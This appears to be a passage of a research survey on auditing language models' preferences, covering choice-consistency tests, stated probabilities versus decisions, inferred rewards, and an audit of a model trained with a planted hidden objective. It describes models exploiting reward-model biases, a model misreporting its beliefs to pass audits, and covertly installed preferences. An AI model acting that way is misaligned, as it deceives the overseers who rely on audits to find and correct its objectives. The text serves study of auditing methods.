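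The second test offered the same portfolio twice, under the letters A and B. A model without a bias would choose each letter half the time, but most models nearly always chose the same one. The third test added a portfolio worse than the other two, which should not affect the choice between them. A score of 0.122 means that the odds of choosing one over the other changed by a factor of about 15.

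Buchanan and Foster point out that a preference for a letter is harmless when the two portfolios are identical. It matters more in an audit, where it can look like a hidden objective, as with the shopping assistant that always recommends the first suitable product on a list.

Before calculating most of the other scores, the researchers removed this bias by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The high transitivity scores therefore describe a model's averaged preferences, not the choices a user would see from a single prompt. Reasoning might also change the results. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the standard axioms of expected utility, but substantially fewer in models that reasoned for longer.

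Buchanan and Foster then assumed a specific utility function,

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in percent, and a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with $\beta$ between 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) and 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Consider a portfolio with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another with 8% and 20%. The two are equally good when $\beta$ is $4/580\approx 0.0069$, so the formula predicts that Qwen would choose the first and Ministral the second. An investor who simply asked for a good portfolio would get a different one depending on the model.

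The formula fitted some models much better than others. It explained 98% of the variation in Gemma 4's preferences, but the corresponding measure for Claude 4.6 Sonnet was only 0.425, though the two measures are not directly comparable. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen level of risk aversion and report that its choices matched the target closely. This is useful for an investor with known preferences, but a developer could also install a preference without the investor's knowledge.

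### Stated beliefs and actual decisions

When outcomes are uncertain, a model's decisions depend on both the probabilities and the values it assigns to them. A model that recommends an unnecessary treatment might overestimate the risk of disease, or it might favour the treatment for some other reason. An auditor could try to separate these explanations by asking the model for its probabilities, but this works only if its answers reflect what drives its decisions.

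The probabilities should at least be consistent with one another, and a linear program can check this. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. Someone who sells the model a 50-cent bet on each outcome, at the model's own odds, collects 55 cents and always pays out 50, because exactly one bet wins. In Andrews's version, the linear program finds the largest profit that someone could guarantee per dollar of bets, which is 5 cents in this example. If the maximum is zero, the probabilities are consistent.

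Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether language models' stated probabilities fit their decisions. They gave descriptions of patients to GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation a model estimated the probability of a disease, and in a separate one it decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in young children and crying in young children. Each task had 200 cases, which the researchers ran five times.

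The first test checks whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. For example, a model might give two groups of patients the same 30% chance of disease but diagnose it more often in the group that turns out to be ill. It must then have used information that its stated probability didn't reflect. This happened in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the effect was often small. Predicting the disease from both the decision and the stated probability, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the other models. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek R1, the true average could be zero.

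The second test uses a linear program whose unknowns are the values of the decisions. Let $d_a$ be how much better decision $a$ is when the patient has the disease than when they do not. The researchers sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability. If $q_{ak}$ is the share of cases in group $k$ that received decision $a$, then the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad&\gamma\\\text{subject to}\quad&\sum_a d_a\,(q_{a,k+1}-q_{ak})\ge\gamma\quad\text{for each pair of neighbouring groups whose shares differ},\\&0\le d_a\le 1,\end{aligned}$$

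with one decision fixed at 0 and another at 1. The researchers solve it for every choice of those two and keep the highest result. As the stated probability rises, decisions should shift towards those that are relatively better for a sick patient. A negative result means that no values of $d_a$ make this true.

For example, suppose there were only two decisions and three groups, and a model recommended treatment in 20%, then 60%, then 30% of cases as its stated probability rose. If treatment is relatively better for the sick, the drop from 60% to 30% is in the wrong direction. If it is relatively worse for them, the rise from 20% to 60% is. The best possible $\gamma$ is −0.3, so no consistent values could explain these recommendations.

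In 9 of the 16 combinations $\gamma$ was clearly positive, and in 6 it might have been zero. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly failed, with a score of just −0.011. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' stated probabilities are imperfect but informative summaries of what drives their decisions.

Yamin and colleagues also prove that the two conditions together are essentially all that anyone can test from the outside without assuming what the model values. They acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass, which is discouraging for an auditor who suspects deception. For example, a model that always reported half of its real probability would pass both tests, because its reports would still put the patients in the right order and leave nothing out. A model that diagnosed too readily because someone profits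 from treatment could also pass, since the tests allow it any values.

### Do language models have utility functions?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues drew stronger conclusions from models' choices. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. They found that larger models had more coherent preferences and that some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value people's lives differently depending on their country.

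Such a fit always produces numbers, even when the preferences are incoherent. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. The standard method gives all three the same utility, as if the model were indifferent, and predicts 50% for every pair. An auditor therefore has to check how well the utilities predict choices left out of the fit, and whether the utilities stay the same when the wording or order changes.

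In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar systematically varied the details of the choices. According to Andrews, they found that substantial incoherence remained, so the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding is still in dispute. The two results do not entirely conflict, because preferences can become more coherent as models grow and still be far from fitting a single utility function.

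Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, advises against inferring a stable utility function from any of these tests. The results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. Afriat's theorem also assumes one agent with explicit budgets, so researchers have to decide what counts as a budget when a model writes text. Rawat recommends using the tests to diagnose a trained system. If rewording a question reverses a model's preference between two suppliers, the operator has learned something important without deciding whether the model has a utility function.

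### Inferring rewards from text

Inverse reinforcement learning does not need prices or budgets, so researchers can apply it directly to a model's answers. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested it on models whose true reward was known. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from examples of text.

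The candidate rewards were weighted sums of the numbers that represent a piece of text inside the original model. The method looked for weights that gave non-toxic text a higher reward than toxic text by a clear margin, and it penalised mistakes more heavily than it rewarded correct answers. On sentences with known labels, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

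This test was easier than a real audit because the researchers had already sorted the examples by toxicity. The method only had to learn to tell the texts that should score higher from the rest. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would not know how to sort the examples.

The researchers also used the recovered rewards to train fresh copies of the models. The table shows the estimated probability of a toxic continuation on a standard set of prompts.

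| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before toxicity training | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| With the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| With the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, this is good evidence that the recovered reward captured what mattered. The result for the larger model is less informative, because the original reward hardly affected that model either.

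Many rewards fitted about equally well, as theory predicts. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the reward while training on the smaller model, and compared eight that had similarly good scores. Some mainly punished toxic text, and others mainly rewarded harmless text. They see this variety as a strength because it offers a choice of plausible rewards, but it also gives an auditor a reason not to report any one of them as the model's objective.

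*The Alignment Auditor*, by some of the same researchers, therefore keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It compares a model's answer after toxicity training with the answer that the earlier version gave to the same prompt. If the difference between their rewards is $\Delta$, the probability that the trained model prefers its own answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\Delta}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Weights that make the observed preferences likely gain probability, and the others lose it. A feasible reward set excludes objectives completely, but here an objective that fits badly only becomes less probable, so a few inconsistent answers do not rule out the truth.

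The ground truth was again a toxicity classifier, and the models had up to about a billion parameters. The researchers added the data in five rounds. The distribution narrowed each time, and its predictions for Llama 3.2 (1B) improved. They then trained the original model on the average of the distribution. Training on the average from the first round produced text that avoided toxic words but repeated itself, lost the topic or broke off. From the second round on, toxicity fell about as much as with the real classifier. A later version of the study extends the method to helpfulness.

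The training result is better evidence than the narrowing of the distribution. In this kind of model, every new batch of comparisons narrows the distribution, even if the comparisons contradict one another. If half favoured one answer and half the other, the distribution would narrow around indifference. It can also narrow around a wrong answer when the model is missing a feature. In one of Rawat's simulations, a method inferred what a job seeker wanted but ignored differences in working conditions. The resulting policy stayed at 91% of the best achievable value however many comparisons the method received, while a method with the right features reached 99.9% after 25 comparisons.

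In *The Alignment Auditor*, uncertainty about the reward rose almost exactly in line with a text's distance from the training data, so it can warn an auditor about unfamiliar inputs. The paper also compares the model with an earlier version, which could help an auditor see what training changed without having to specify the change in advance. But the auditor needs access to the earlier version, and the comparison would not reveal a hidden objective already present in both.

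### The planted objective

The researchers in both of these studies knew they were looking for toxicity, but the teams that searched for the objective planted by Marks and colleagues did not know what kind of objective they were looking for. Marks and colleagues had invented 52 biases for the reward model, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and had described them in training documents. The model exploited even some biases that the documents described but that it had never been trained to exploit.

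The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data. They searched the data for suspicious material, studied the model's internal activity and tried to provoke revealing answers. Finding the documents about the biases was especially helpful because they described what the model was exploiting. The unsuccessful team had neither the weights nor the data and could only send the model prompts and read its replies, so the exercise cannot show how much the weights and the data each contributed.

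Nobody appears to have given this model Afriat's test, but a model that reliably preferred whatever the reward model would score highest should pass with an efficiency index of 1. The test detects contradictory choices, and a model that consistently pursues a hidden objective does not make any.

Comparing two recipes that differ only in chocolate could have revealed one of the biases, if an auditor had thought to try it. An auditor who recorded all 52 relevant features could in principle have inferred a weight for each, but the weights would not have explained why the model had these odd preferences. Aiming to include chocolate in recipes leads to the same choices as aiming for a high score from a reward model that gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate, as long as the reward model's scoring stays the same.

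The auditor could use Højmark and colleagues' method to test whether the model adds chocolate for its own sake or to raise its reward-model score. They would train one copy of the model on documents stating that the reward model now penalises chocolate. If only that copy stops adding chocolate, the model was adding it to raise the score.
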